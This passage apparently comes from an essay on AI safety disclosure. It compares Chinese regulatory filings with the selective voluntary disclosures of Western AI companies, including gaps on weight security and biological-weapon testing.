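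The argument from regulation is strongest when officials test for the harm the reader is worried about. Someone concerned about illegal content in a Chinese app can reasonably give a filing some weight. But the filing tests have no dedicated category for biological weapons or loss of control, so deferring to the regulator on those risks leaves nobody clearly responsible for finding problems.

### Gaps in Western disclosure

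Western companies also choose much of what they publish. California and the EU now require some documents, but companies can still change what they disclose voluntarily. For example, xAI answered earlier editions of the institute's survey but didn't answer it in 2026.

Some omissions are common to the whole industry. The institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. OpenAI and Google have an obvious commercial reason to guard their weights, so an outsider can assume some protection without knowing whether it is adequate. Developers have much less commercial reason to test whether an open-weight model would help with biological weapons, so a missing result there deserves more suspicion, whichever country the developer is in.
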